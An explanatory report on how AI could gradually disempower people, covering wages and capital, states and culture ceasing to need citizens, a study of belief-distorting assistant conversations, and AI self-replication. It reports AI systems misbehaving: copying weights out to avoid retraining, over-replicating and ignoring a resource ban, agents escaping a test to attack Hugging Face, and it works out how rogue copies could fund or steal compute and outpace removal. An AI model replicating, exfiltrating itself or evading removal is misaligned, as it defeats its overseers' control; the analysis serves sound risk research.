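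| Savings | Income today | After wages fall | With $20,000 a year from the state for each adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $1,200 | $41,200 |
| $100,000 | $65,000 | $6,200 | $46,200 |
| $1.5 million | $135,000 | $76,200 | $116,200 |

The wealthiest household hardly needs its wages, while the one without savings depends entirely on the state. Faster growth might raise the return on savings, but even a 15% return would give the middle household only $16,200 without state payments, and the household without savings would gain nothing.

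Ordinary savers may also miss the best investments. *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI when an American with a retirement account could not. Poor countries have usually caught up with rich ones by importing machines and know-how that made their workers more productive, but full automation would remove most of the benefit of having those workers.

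*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that these inequalities could become permanent. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get rich by working. If everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. So a household that starts with nothing stays at nothing unless somebody gives it money.

Supporting people who can't earn a living might become very cheap. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled sixteen times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This wouldn't take long in an economy that doubles every few months, but it would take about 67 years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Whether governments would tax that wealth may depend on how much they still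 need their citizens.

### Would people keep what they own?

The argument that ownership will protect people assumes that those who own the economy at the start will go on owning it. Beren Millidge disputes this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), using the example of European aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the land and controlled politics. Within two centuries they had become a minor force, even though factories and railways needed huge investments and the aristocrats had capital to invest.

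Millidge thinks this happened because the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and most of the growth went to newcomers. Aristocrats could have spread their money across the new industries, but it is hard to invest in companies that don't exist yet or don't need outside money. Landlords knew what a field produced, so they could charge a farmer nearly all of it. They didn't know this about factories, so industrialists kept much of the profit. AI agents might build up their own capital in the same way, from gains that human investors fail to foresee.

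If the original owners start with the whole economy and lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they have half of the economy after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 229. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than half of the new value. If their share halved every round, it would be below 1% after seven. Faster growth would make each round shorter, so the owners would lose their share sooner.

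Millidge accepts that the owners can grow wealthier even as their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy grows by 18% in a round and their share falls by 1%, their wealth still rises by about 17%. They could live better every year while their influence disappeared.

Readers disagree about this history in the replies to *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong. One points out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another answers that this counts only the families that survived, and mentions the French royals and the Qing dynasty. A larger weakness in the comparison is that the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people. For humanity as a whole to lose its capital, AI systems would have to own or control it, and the law doesn't currently let them own anything.

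AI managers might control companies even if people still own the shares. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with shares in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects this problem to get worse when the managers are AI systems that work faster than anyone can follow. One LessWrong reader replies that properly aligned AI systems would remove the problem. It would be as if the aristocrats had owned a tenth of the capital and had a tenth of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. That is a good answer if alignment works and doesn't put a company at a disadvantage, but without alignment, shareholders would have a claim on profits they couldn't check.

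### Firms that trade with one another

Critch's production web is a scenario in which owners lose control of their firms through ordinary business. Software companies sell an assistant that helps managers run their firms. It works so well that managers let it take over, and the firms with the fewest people involved negotiate and deliver fastest. These firms increasingly deal with one another. Eventually builders, power companies, suppliers of materials and robot factories form a network that can operate without anyone outside it. Directors can no longer tell whether the firms are serving them. By the time people are sure the firms aren't, they rely on the network for their basic needs and can't shut it down.

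Firms could still have customers if people had no wages to spend, because wages aren't the only source of demand. Owners can spend their dividends on yachts, governments can buy weapons, and firms can sell to each other. For example, a steel company can buy robots to mine ore, then sell the steel to the company that makes the robots. Economists count the steel company's investment in robots as final demand, along with what households and governments buy, even if no person ever uses the steel.

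In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when this sort of expansion could pay for itself. They treat AI workers as "artificial labour", which does human work but which firms can own and reproduce like machines. "Automation breakaway" happens when savings from capital and artificial labour can fund further automation without savings from human workers.

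Suppose an economy's income is 100, and automation costs 25 a year. Owners of ordinary capital get 40 and save 30% of it, while owners of AI workers get 20 and save half. Together they save 22, so automation still needs some of the savings of human workers, who get the other 40. Now suppose further automation is inefficient and total income falls to 98. Owners of ordinary capital still get 40, but owners of AI workers get 32 and human workers get only 26. At the same saving rates, the owners now save 28, which is enough to pay for automation by themselves even if its cost has risen to 27. A shift in who gets the income can therefore cause breakaway even while the economy shrinks a little.

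In the model, automation can also stall if it cuts wages too early, because this destroys savings that further automation still depends on. Breakaway doesn't necessarily impoverish workers, whose income can rise or fall depending on how easily AI replaces them. Edhan and Hellman's paper is a theoretical draft and doesn't estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway.

Breakaway removes one reason for firms to care about workers, but the owners of capital still decide how much to save and spend. As long as they can demand dividends, the economy serves at least them. Critch's scenario also requires that the owners lose the ability to make firms stop reinvesting. Production could then grow forever without serving anyone, and this could happen without any firm choosing it, as each firm would only be buying from its fastest supplier.

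### The labour market in 2026

So far there is little sign of a general collapse in employment. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study at Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report no widespread displacement, but they find that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Wu finds no spike in graduate unemployment. Both findings can be true because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take another job or stay at university without becoming unemployed.

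Firms are adopting AI gradually. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use it. This measure counts a firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated a whole department, so it is a poor guide to how much work AI is doing.

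*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites official figures that American unemployment was 4.4% in February 2026 and that employers cut 92,000 jobs that month. One month of job losses could have many causes. The paper also notes that Amazon's chief executive said in 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce. But a firm that wants to cut costs may find AI a convenient explanation.

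Rohde's main concern is that firms will stop training beginners. AI can often do the work of a junior programmer's first year, but doing that work is how she becomes a senior programmer who can tell when the AI is wrong. Every firm would like to hire experienced people trained by another firm. If they all cut junior posts, there will eventually be too few experienced people, although no firm wanted a shortage. Rohde proposes this mechanism but doesn't measure it. If it is right, the gap among young workers is what we would expect to see first.

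A shortage of experienced people would at first raise their wages, whereas the wage ceiling would make pay fall with the price of AI in jobs that AI can do completely. The employment figures can't show whether pay is falling in this way, because they count jobs, not wages.

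## Would governments and culture still serve people they no longer need?

People who can't earn a living could still vote for a government that supports them. This protects them only if governments keep listening to voters whose work and taxes they can do without. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might stop listening, and that culture could stop serving people for a similar reason. Their paper came out in January 2025 and later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as a position paper, a type of paper that defends a view. It makes six claims:

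1. People influence the economy, the state and culture, and these systems mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
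4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If they all drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

### Explicit and implicit control

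Someone who buys coffee from a café because it pays its farmers well is using explicit control over the economy. Implicit control is the reason there is any coffee to buy. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work mainly for their own benefit, and they spend their wages on things people want. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. An economy in which people are most of the workers and customers will tend to serve people, even if nobody plans it.

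Explicit control partly depends on implicit control. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave may face strikes, unpaid taxes and an army that won't obey him. If he didn't need workers, taxpayers or soldiers, he could ignore the result more easily.

Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That also means there is no direct evidence of what happens when it disappears. Implicit control has given people only weak protection. Governments that relied entirely on human workers and soldiers have still seized property and committed genocide. Kulveit and colleagues claim that such governments at least couldn't abandon everybody's basic needs for long without collapsing, and that AI could remove this limit.

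### What a state needs from its citizens

Taxes give citizens leverage because a government that harms its workers also reduces its own revenue. Suppose a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work. If half the workforce strikes for a month, the state loses 40% of that month's revenue. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and work provides only 5% of revenue, the same strike costs the state 2.5%. Ministers would then have more reason to worry about the companies moving abroad than about the strikers.

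Soldiers and police give citizens leverage because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Armed drones and robots would have no relatives among the protesters, and they would refuse an order only if somebody had designed them to. A parliament could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, and the AI might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts. But the parliament would need a way to check that the army hadn't changed the software.

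A government also needs officials to carry out its decisions. Clerks can delay an unjust order or leak it to a newspaper, and judges can strike it down. A ruler who wants to cut off benefits to a region that voted against him now needs many people to cooperate. With an automated benefits system, he might need only the few who can change its settings. And if AI systems also draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need another AI system to find out what their rights are.

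People can revolt as a last resort. Even dictators usually try to keep hunger and anger below the point where people rise up, because watching a whole population takes so many informers. AI can read everyone's messages at once, so the police could find the organisers before a protest begins. And if robots kept the power stations and ports running, a general strike would no longer bring the country to a halt.

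Citizens could lose some of these forms of leverage long before others. Software can already process tax returns, but an army without soldiers is much further off. Citizens who no longer paid much tax could still rely on the conscience of soldiers for many years, and could use that time to strengthen their rights.

### Oil states as a test

Some governments, called rentier states, already need little money from their citizens because they live mainly on income from natural resources such as oil. A ruler who can pay his army by selling oil has less reason to offer people a say in return for their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a precedent for governments that would live on taxes from AI.

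But some countries with a lot of oil treat their citizens well. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when companies found oil off its coast in 1969. It stayed one, and it saves much of the oil money in a fund for future generations. So institutions that people built while the state needed their work and taxes can survive a large new source of income. Norway doesn't fully test whether a government would serve people it no longer needs, however, since most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

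Kuwait is closer to the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Its citizens pay no income tax, get free health care and often have government jobs. They also had an elected parliament until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it for up to four years. Kuwaitis lost much of their formal influence but remained well off by world standards.

Kuwait also poses a problem for the theory. Most of its residents are foreign workers, and the country couldn't run without them, yet they can't vote and have little say in how it treats them. Evidently, a state's need for people's work doesn't give them influence unless they can withhold that work together, which workers can hardly do when their visas depend on their employers.

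Pensioners are a problem for the theory because rich democracies spend large sums on their pensions and health care, even though they pay less tax than they did when they worked and no army needs them. This is partly because pensioners vote in large numbers, their children would otherwise have to support them, and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. The theory's defenders can reply that these protections depend on pensioners living among working people whom the state needs, and that if nobody worked, only votes and sympathy would be left.

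Oil money replaces only one of the four sources of leverage, since people still staff the armies, police forces and ministries of every oil state. The record of these states could therefore understate the danger from AI. It could also overstate the danger, because many oil states had weak institutions before they had oil. The comparison still suggests that a country would have a better chance of staying like Norway if it secured its citizens' rights before the money from AI arrived.

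### Ideas that no longer need productive believers

Culture has depended on people even more than governments have. Until recently, only people could write a song or comfort a friend, and an idea could spread only if people repeated it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in creative work and companionship as well as in offices. An AI system can write a different story for every reader at almost no cost. An AI adviser can influence what someone believes before he has discussed the matter with anyone else. If he has an AI companion that is always patient and available, its opinions may come to matter more to him than his friends' do.

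Ideas that harm the people who hold them have usually had trouble lasting. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none now, because they could replace the dead only by finding converts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but would no longer have to once AI had made human labour obsolete.

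If ideas no longer depend on productive believers, they could spread because they hold people's attention or suit the companies that run the AI systems. AI systems might also repeat ideas to one another. A belief that people should leave all important decisions to AI, for example, could make its believers passive and poor. In the past, a community that adopted it would have fallen behind its neighbours. If AI systems did the community's work, it might prosper anyway, and its neighbours might copy it.

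The old limit also had drawbacks. It favoured cultures that drove people to work and fight, and it ruled out ways of life that were pleasant but unproductive. People who no longer had to be useful could choose their beliefs and customs for better reasons. Without the limit, the future of culture is harder to predict, but not necessarily worse.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper doubts that AI-made culture would deceive everybody about the state of the world. He asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people are starving while the country builds gold statues to AI gods. A democracy would probably correct such an obvious error. Errors that leave people comfortable would be harder to campaign against, because politicians couldn't point to hunger as evidence.

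### How one loss could lead to another

If governments still worked, they could make up for damage elsewhere, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection would weaken as the need for it grew. Suppose a law requires a human doctor to approve every prescription. Companies that sell diagnostic software would earn more without the law, so they spend part of their profits on lobbying and on advertisements that portray the doctor as a needless delay. If parliament repeals the law, the companies earn more and can spend more on lobbying against the next one. Meanwhile, doctors have less money to lobby, and patients get used to managing without them.

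Losing influence can also provoke resistance. Doctors who lose their jobs have more time to campaign, and their patients may vote for the party that promises to bring them back. The total loss depends on how much further loss each loss causes, after accounting for this resistance. If each point of influence lost leads to the loss of another half a point, the total approaches two points (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each point leads to the loss of 1.1 more, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the second case, but they do not estimate this rate, which probably differs between countries and industries.

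Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a related account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until some event triggers a collapse it can't recover from. These harms are mostly familiar, such as misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually treat them as social problems, separate from threats to humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation hides how such problems can become threats to survival.

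To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. Each year, harms from AI remove 12 points and repairs restore 10. A severe banking crisis would remove 40 points. The society would easily survive that crisis in the first year, but after 30 years it would have only 40 points left, and the same crisis would destroy it. An investigator might then blame the bankers, although the society had been weakening for three decades. If repairs restored 12 points a year from the start, its resilience would stay at 100.

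Kasirzadeh leaves open how to find the threshold at which a society becomes too fragile. This makes her hypothesis hard to test, since a society that survives a crisis may not have reached the threshold yet. Her account also requires a breakdown, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that might work better than ever by ordinary measures while serving people less and less. Stronger banks and better backup systems would help against the danger Kasirzadeh describes, but they could make the other danger worse by keeping an economy running smoothly even as it ignores people. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes both accounts for not explaining the social mechanisms they rely on.

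### If everyone had a loyal adviser

The most discussed objection to the argument comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. On LessWrong, he told Kulveit and colleagues that he doubted their scenario was plausible if developers learned to make each AI system reliably do what its user intends, at little extra cost. A shareholder could then ask her AI system whether a proposed change would leave her without power, and vote against it if so. Greenblatt doesn't mind if AI systems make the daily decisions; for him, "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits."

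He also relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that a loyal AI system could do for its owner whatever a selfish one could do to gain influence, such as buying land. If so, people who start with most of the world's wealth should keep about the same share of it, as long as they save as much as their competitors do and nobody can simply kill them.

One of the paper's authors agreed that the objection was obvious and that the paper hadn't directly answered it. In the thread, the authors replied that companies and governments, rather than individuals, build and run most AI systems, so a system may be loyal to an organisation whose interests differ from those of the people in it. Even chief executives and prime ministers, they argued, often serve their organisations more than they direct them. A government's AI system might also get muddled instructions, with one faction wanting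 it to promote world peace and another wanting it to put the country first, and end up strengthening whichever part of the government won. A law-abiding adviser may also be of limited use. One author imagines a system that tells its user he is losing his influence and that only a massive reform of the government would help, but then says it can't advise him on destabilising the government and offers mental health advice instead.

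Good advice also helps only if people act on it. One reader argues that people who listen to their AI advisers would keep their own influence, so even if only 1% listened, humanity's influence might shrink a hundredfold but wouldn't vanish. Another replies that some problems need nearly everyone to decide wisely. If half of all officials asked their AI systems how to avoid a foolish rule, and the other half asked how to follow it without embarrassment, the rule might well survive. A treaty to stop companies from cutting back their oversight of AI would likewise fail if half of the decision-makers refused to join.

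A defender of the paper illustrated the disagreement with a contest between two groups, each with its own AI system. Group A tells its system to make the group as powerful as possible within a week. Group B gives the same instruction but insists that its people stay in charge. He predicts that Group A would win, but that its people would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt questioned why only one group should survive. He suggested giving B a random head start or delay of up to three months, since real competitors are rarely level. Suppose keeping people in charge sets B back half a month, once. If every head start and delay in that range is equally likely, B still finishes first about 42% of the time, compared with 50% without the setback. A permanent slowdown is much worse for B. If the groups start out equal and B's resources fall 2% relative to A's every month, B has about 23% of their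 combined resources after five years and less than 1% after twenty.

Greenblatt identified this as a central disagreement. He expects keeping AI systems loyal to be a one-time cost, and he thinks the paper's defenders expect an ongoing one. Nobody knows which is right. Designing a loyal system might be a one-time expense, but checking what it does would cost something every day. The faster AI systems worked, the more a company would gain by skipping the checks.

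Even if Greenblatt is right, his conclusion offers most people little comfort. He expects *some* people to keep most of the power, and he says he worries about people using AI to seize much more of it. Other participants in the thread also consider a concentration of power among a few people more likely than the complete loss of human influence. If three company owners ran the world, humanity would not have lost its agency by this report's definition, but nearly every person would have. An ordinary citizen's adviser can tell her exactly how the state came to need her less, but that doesn't give her anything to bargain with.

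In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) has since suggested a partial remedy, which is to require AI developers to let other companies adjust their models. Customers could then choose a firm that aligns a model with their own interests, and developers wouldn't have to publish the weights. This would help with the problem that AI systems serve the organisations that build them, but it would help much less if customers preferred an adviser that flatters them.

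### Evidence from everyday conversations

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on what kind of adviser people prefer. It examines 1.5 million of people's conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two also wrote the paper with Kulveit.

The study counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has satellite navigation isn't disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the study mainly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could have had one of these effects. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical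 ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest from none to severe.

| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe potential: relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
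| Any moderate or severe potential: health, and society and culture | About 5% each |
| Any moderate or severe potential: software development | Below 1% |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which the AI could seriously distort someone's beliefs. In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed a conspiracy was following them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages for them word for word. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

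These rates are rough estimates. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so "moderate" counted as close enough to "severe". The first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the second stage. The study covered single conversations and couldn't follow users afterwards, so it probably missed many people who later regretted Claude's advice. The results may also differ for other companies' assistants.

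Users' ratings are more relevant to Greenblatt's objection. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their own values, often because they had already noticed the damage. People can evidently like an adviser that misleads them, and someone who doesn't know he has been misled has no reason to ask for a better one. But ratings don't measure what people would buy, and the study couldn't show how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

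Developers often train an assistant with a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Researchers tested one such model on 360 prompts they had designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. Training of this kind might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. New versions of Claude came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

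None of this measures the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is more permanent and affects whole institutions. Citizens could lose influence over their government even if every one of them had an honest adviser, because the government might no longer need their taxes or military service. Conversely, a country could have thousands of deluded chatbot users whose votes and work still counted.

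*Who's in Charge?* suggests one way the two problems could connect. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. The study mentions that some British members of parliament already seem to use AI to help write their speeches. Suppose the MPs who let an assistant draft everything answer more letters and win more elections, but the drafts shift their positions slightly. Other MPs would have to copy them to keep their seats. People would still hold every seat, but their speeches and letters would gradually reflect less of what they or their voters thought. The Claude conversations can't show whether this is happening, because researchers would have to compare what MPs believed before they used an assistant with what they then said and voted for.

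## Could AI systems spread and sustain themselves without people?

The economic and political routes rely on people to install AI systems, pay for them and keep them running. An AI system that could spread by itself wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, and people might lose control within weeks instead of decades. To last, it would have to copy itself to new computers, buy or steal computing power, survive attempts to remove it, and eventually maintain the factories and power stations that computers depend on. There is good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves in easy conditions, but almost no evidence that they could maintain those factories and power stations.

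### Copying on instruction

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, told 32 AI systems to do this on a machine they already had access to and gave each ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once. Larger models did better. One with 14 billion weights succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%. The tests used models with published weights. Copying a program that relies on a company's server achieves little, because every copy stops when the company switches off the server.

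By May 2026, some models could also break into the other machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested this on servers with one deliberate weakness and no defences. Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' computers, so they had to install Qwen, a model whose weights Alibaba publishes.

| Model | Released | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
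|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so refusals are an obstacle for now. They are a weaker obstacle for models with published weights, because anyone can train the refusals away. One such model, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single data-centre chip and copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention after the first instruction.

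Making a long chain of copies is harder than making one. For a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for a copy made by that copy, and 6% for the next. If each had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would reach the third copy. Each server had a different weakness, so the rate may have fallen because the later servers were harder to break into. All of them were easier to break into than real servers, and the agents had their locations. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

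Cheap household electronics would be much easier to find. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps of self-replication but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in a row. GLM-5.2, a stronger model with published weights, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their usual rate. Saxton, a software blogger, notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, but that the researchers had left a way into the devices unprotected. The researchers call the result an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue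 replicator".

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the necessary skills separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the best success rate on 11 such tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models were good at getting money and computing power but weak at installing themselves and staying installed. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world at the time. Later results from Air and colleagues suggest that installation has since become much less of an obstacle, at least on undefended machines.

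### Copying without being told to

These models were following instructions. An AI takeover would require a system that copied itself without being asked, and the evidence for such behavior is harder to interpret.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 agents the job of keeping an online service running, without telling them to replicate. Over half showed a marked tendency to make more copies of themselves than the job needed. When traffic was heavy, Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in every trial, averaging between six and seven, while Claude Sonnet 4 made two each time, which was never too many. Both models always completed the job.

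The result is less alarming than it sounds, because running extra copies is the normal way to handle heavy traffic and managing the service was the agents' job. An agent that makes six copies when two would be enough is wasteful, but it hasn't escaped. It matters more whether agents stop when told to. When Zhang and colleagues forbade several agents to use more of the system's resources, o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90% to 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 100% to zero, but Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at 100%. The agents still had orders to keep the service fast, which conflicted with the ban, so we can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4 was defiant or just put speed first.

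*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an automatic process kept shutting down the agents' copies. An agent could protect its service only by setting up a separate installation that the process didn't touch. Of the 21 models and settings in the test, 18 produced at least one extra copy in some trials, but 14 never completed the move to a separate installation. The most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed it in 70% of trials. Here too, the agents had been told to keep the service available, so the ones that moved were following instructions. The two studies share much of their set-up and many of their models, and most of those models are now well over a year old.

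In some experiments, models have also copied themselves when doing so served no task a person had set. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others, in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a comparison group. But the researchers had built the situation to see whether this would happen. AISI, which wasn't trying to provoke such behaviour, had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate by the end of 2025.

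An AI system could spread without a motive of its own if a person supplied one. A criminal might release a self-copying model to steal money, and it might keep spreading after his arrest. If it went on to replace humanity, that would still be undirected by this report's definition, because he intended only to steal.

### Paying for computing power, or stealing it

A copy that rents its computer has to pay for it. The number of copies in the next period depends on what they earn and how many of them people remove:

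growth factor = (earnings ÷ running cost) × (1 − share removed)

The population grows only if this factor is above 1. Suppose each copy earns $54 a day and costs $36 a day to run. The ratio is 1.5, so two copies earn enough to run three the next day. If people remove a tenth of the copies each day, the factor is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and the population doubles in a little over two days. If they remove a third, the factor is 1 and the population stays the same size. If they remove 40%, the factor is 0.9 and the population shrinks.

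The running cost in this example, $1.50 an hour, is realistic, since Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a suitable chip for Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2. The earnings are more doubtful. Anyone can rent the same chip and run the same model, so an honest customer has no reason to pay a rogue copy much more than $1.50 an hour. The price of AI limits what the copy can earn, just as it limits people's wages. With a ratio close to 1, removing even a few copies would make the population shrink. To earn $54 a day, the copy would need a skill that its competitors lacked, or it would have to cheat people. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the Anthropic researchers' suggestion that a rogue model might scam people for computing credits.

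AISI tested skills such as buying computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. The tests didn't show whether an AI system with these skills could pay its bills month after month.

Stolen computing power costs the thief almost nothing, so the ratio of earnings to cost no longer matters. The number of copies then depends on how fast they take over new devices and how fast people clear those devices. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on household devices to double in a matter of days. Suppose it doubles every three days. To stop the growth, people would have to clear half of the infected devices within three days of infection. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of ten days for the typical time a company takes to notice an intruder, and few people monitor their televisions as closely as a company monitors its servers. Even if people cleared half of the infected devices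 within ten days, the number of copies would still double about every 4.3 days until suitable devices ran out.

Plenty of devices are vulnerable. Kimwolf, a conventional network of hijacked machines, included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, according to Cybernews. But these devices are very weak. Saxton reports that the Anthropic team needed 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, to run one model with 26 billion weights, and that together they produced roughly 18 words a minute. A thief who somehow joined 1.8 million boxes in groups of 15 would have 120,000 copies of the model, each running at that speed. The copies might be a serious nuisance, but they would be poorly placed to outthink a government with faster AI systems in its own data centres.

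### Surviving attempts at removal

People can't stop copies on thousands of separately owned devices by closing one account or cutting power to one building. Individual copies also don't have to be reliable. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test on an isolated network in which individual attempts to spread often failed, but the remaining copies kept trying until one succeeded. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 92%.

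Copies can also pass on what they learn. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that a small Qwen model's success rate in the Anthropic tests rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, because each generation could read notes left by earlier ones. Farmer and Belin predicted this kind of inheritance in 1991, in which offspring receive improvements directly. If notes about avoiding removal spread in the same way, selection would favour the copies that people found hardest to delete.

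None of this shows that AI copies would survive a determined effort to remove them. Air and colleagues' servers had no defences. Ordinary computer worms can persist for years. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still turning up on old machines more than ten years later, though by then it did little harm. A rogue AI system might likewise persist on neglected machines without threatening anyone's control of anything important.

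Removal is much easier when people own the computers and know which ones to stop. On 28 July 2026, AISI staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but an unnoticed intrusion can last much longer.

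### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no person had told them to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts how the agents got out of a test of their hacking skills that people had set up inside OpenAI.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible. Lo and Zhao counted about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test as taking part. Digital Trends reports that the agents left notes for one another.

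This is good evidence that joint action can arise without a human organiser. Human strangers would need time to trust one another and agree on a plan. Agents with the same training, working on the same test, are likely to favour the same idea, and they need only a place to exchange messages. So a safety plan can't assume that agents in a large group will act independently.

The break-in is poor evidence of lasting independence. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and they would have stopped if OpenAI had stopped paying. In terms of the growth condition, their earnings were zero and OpenAI covered their whole running cost.

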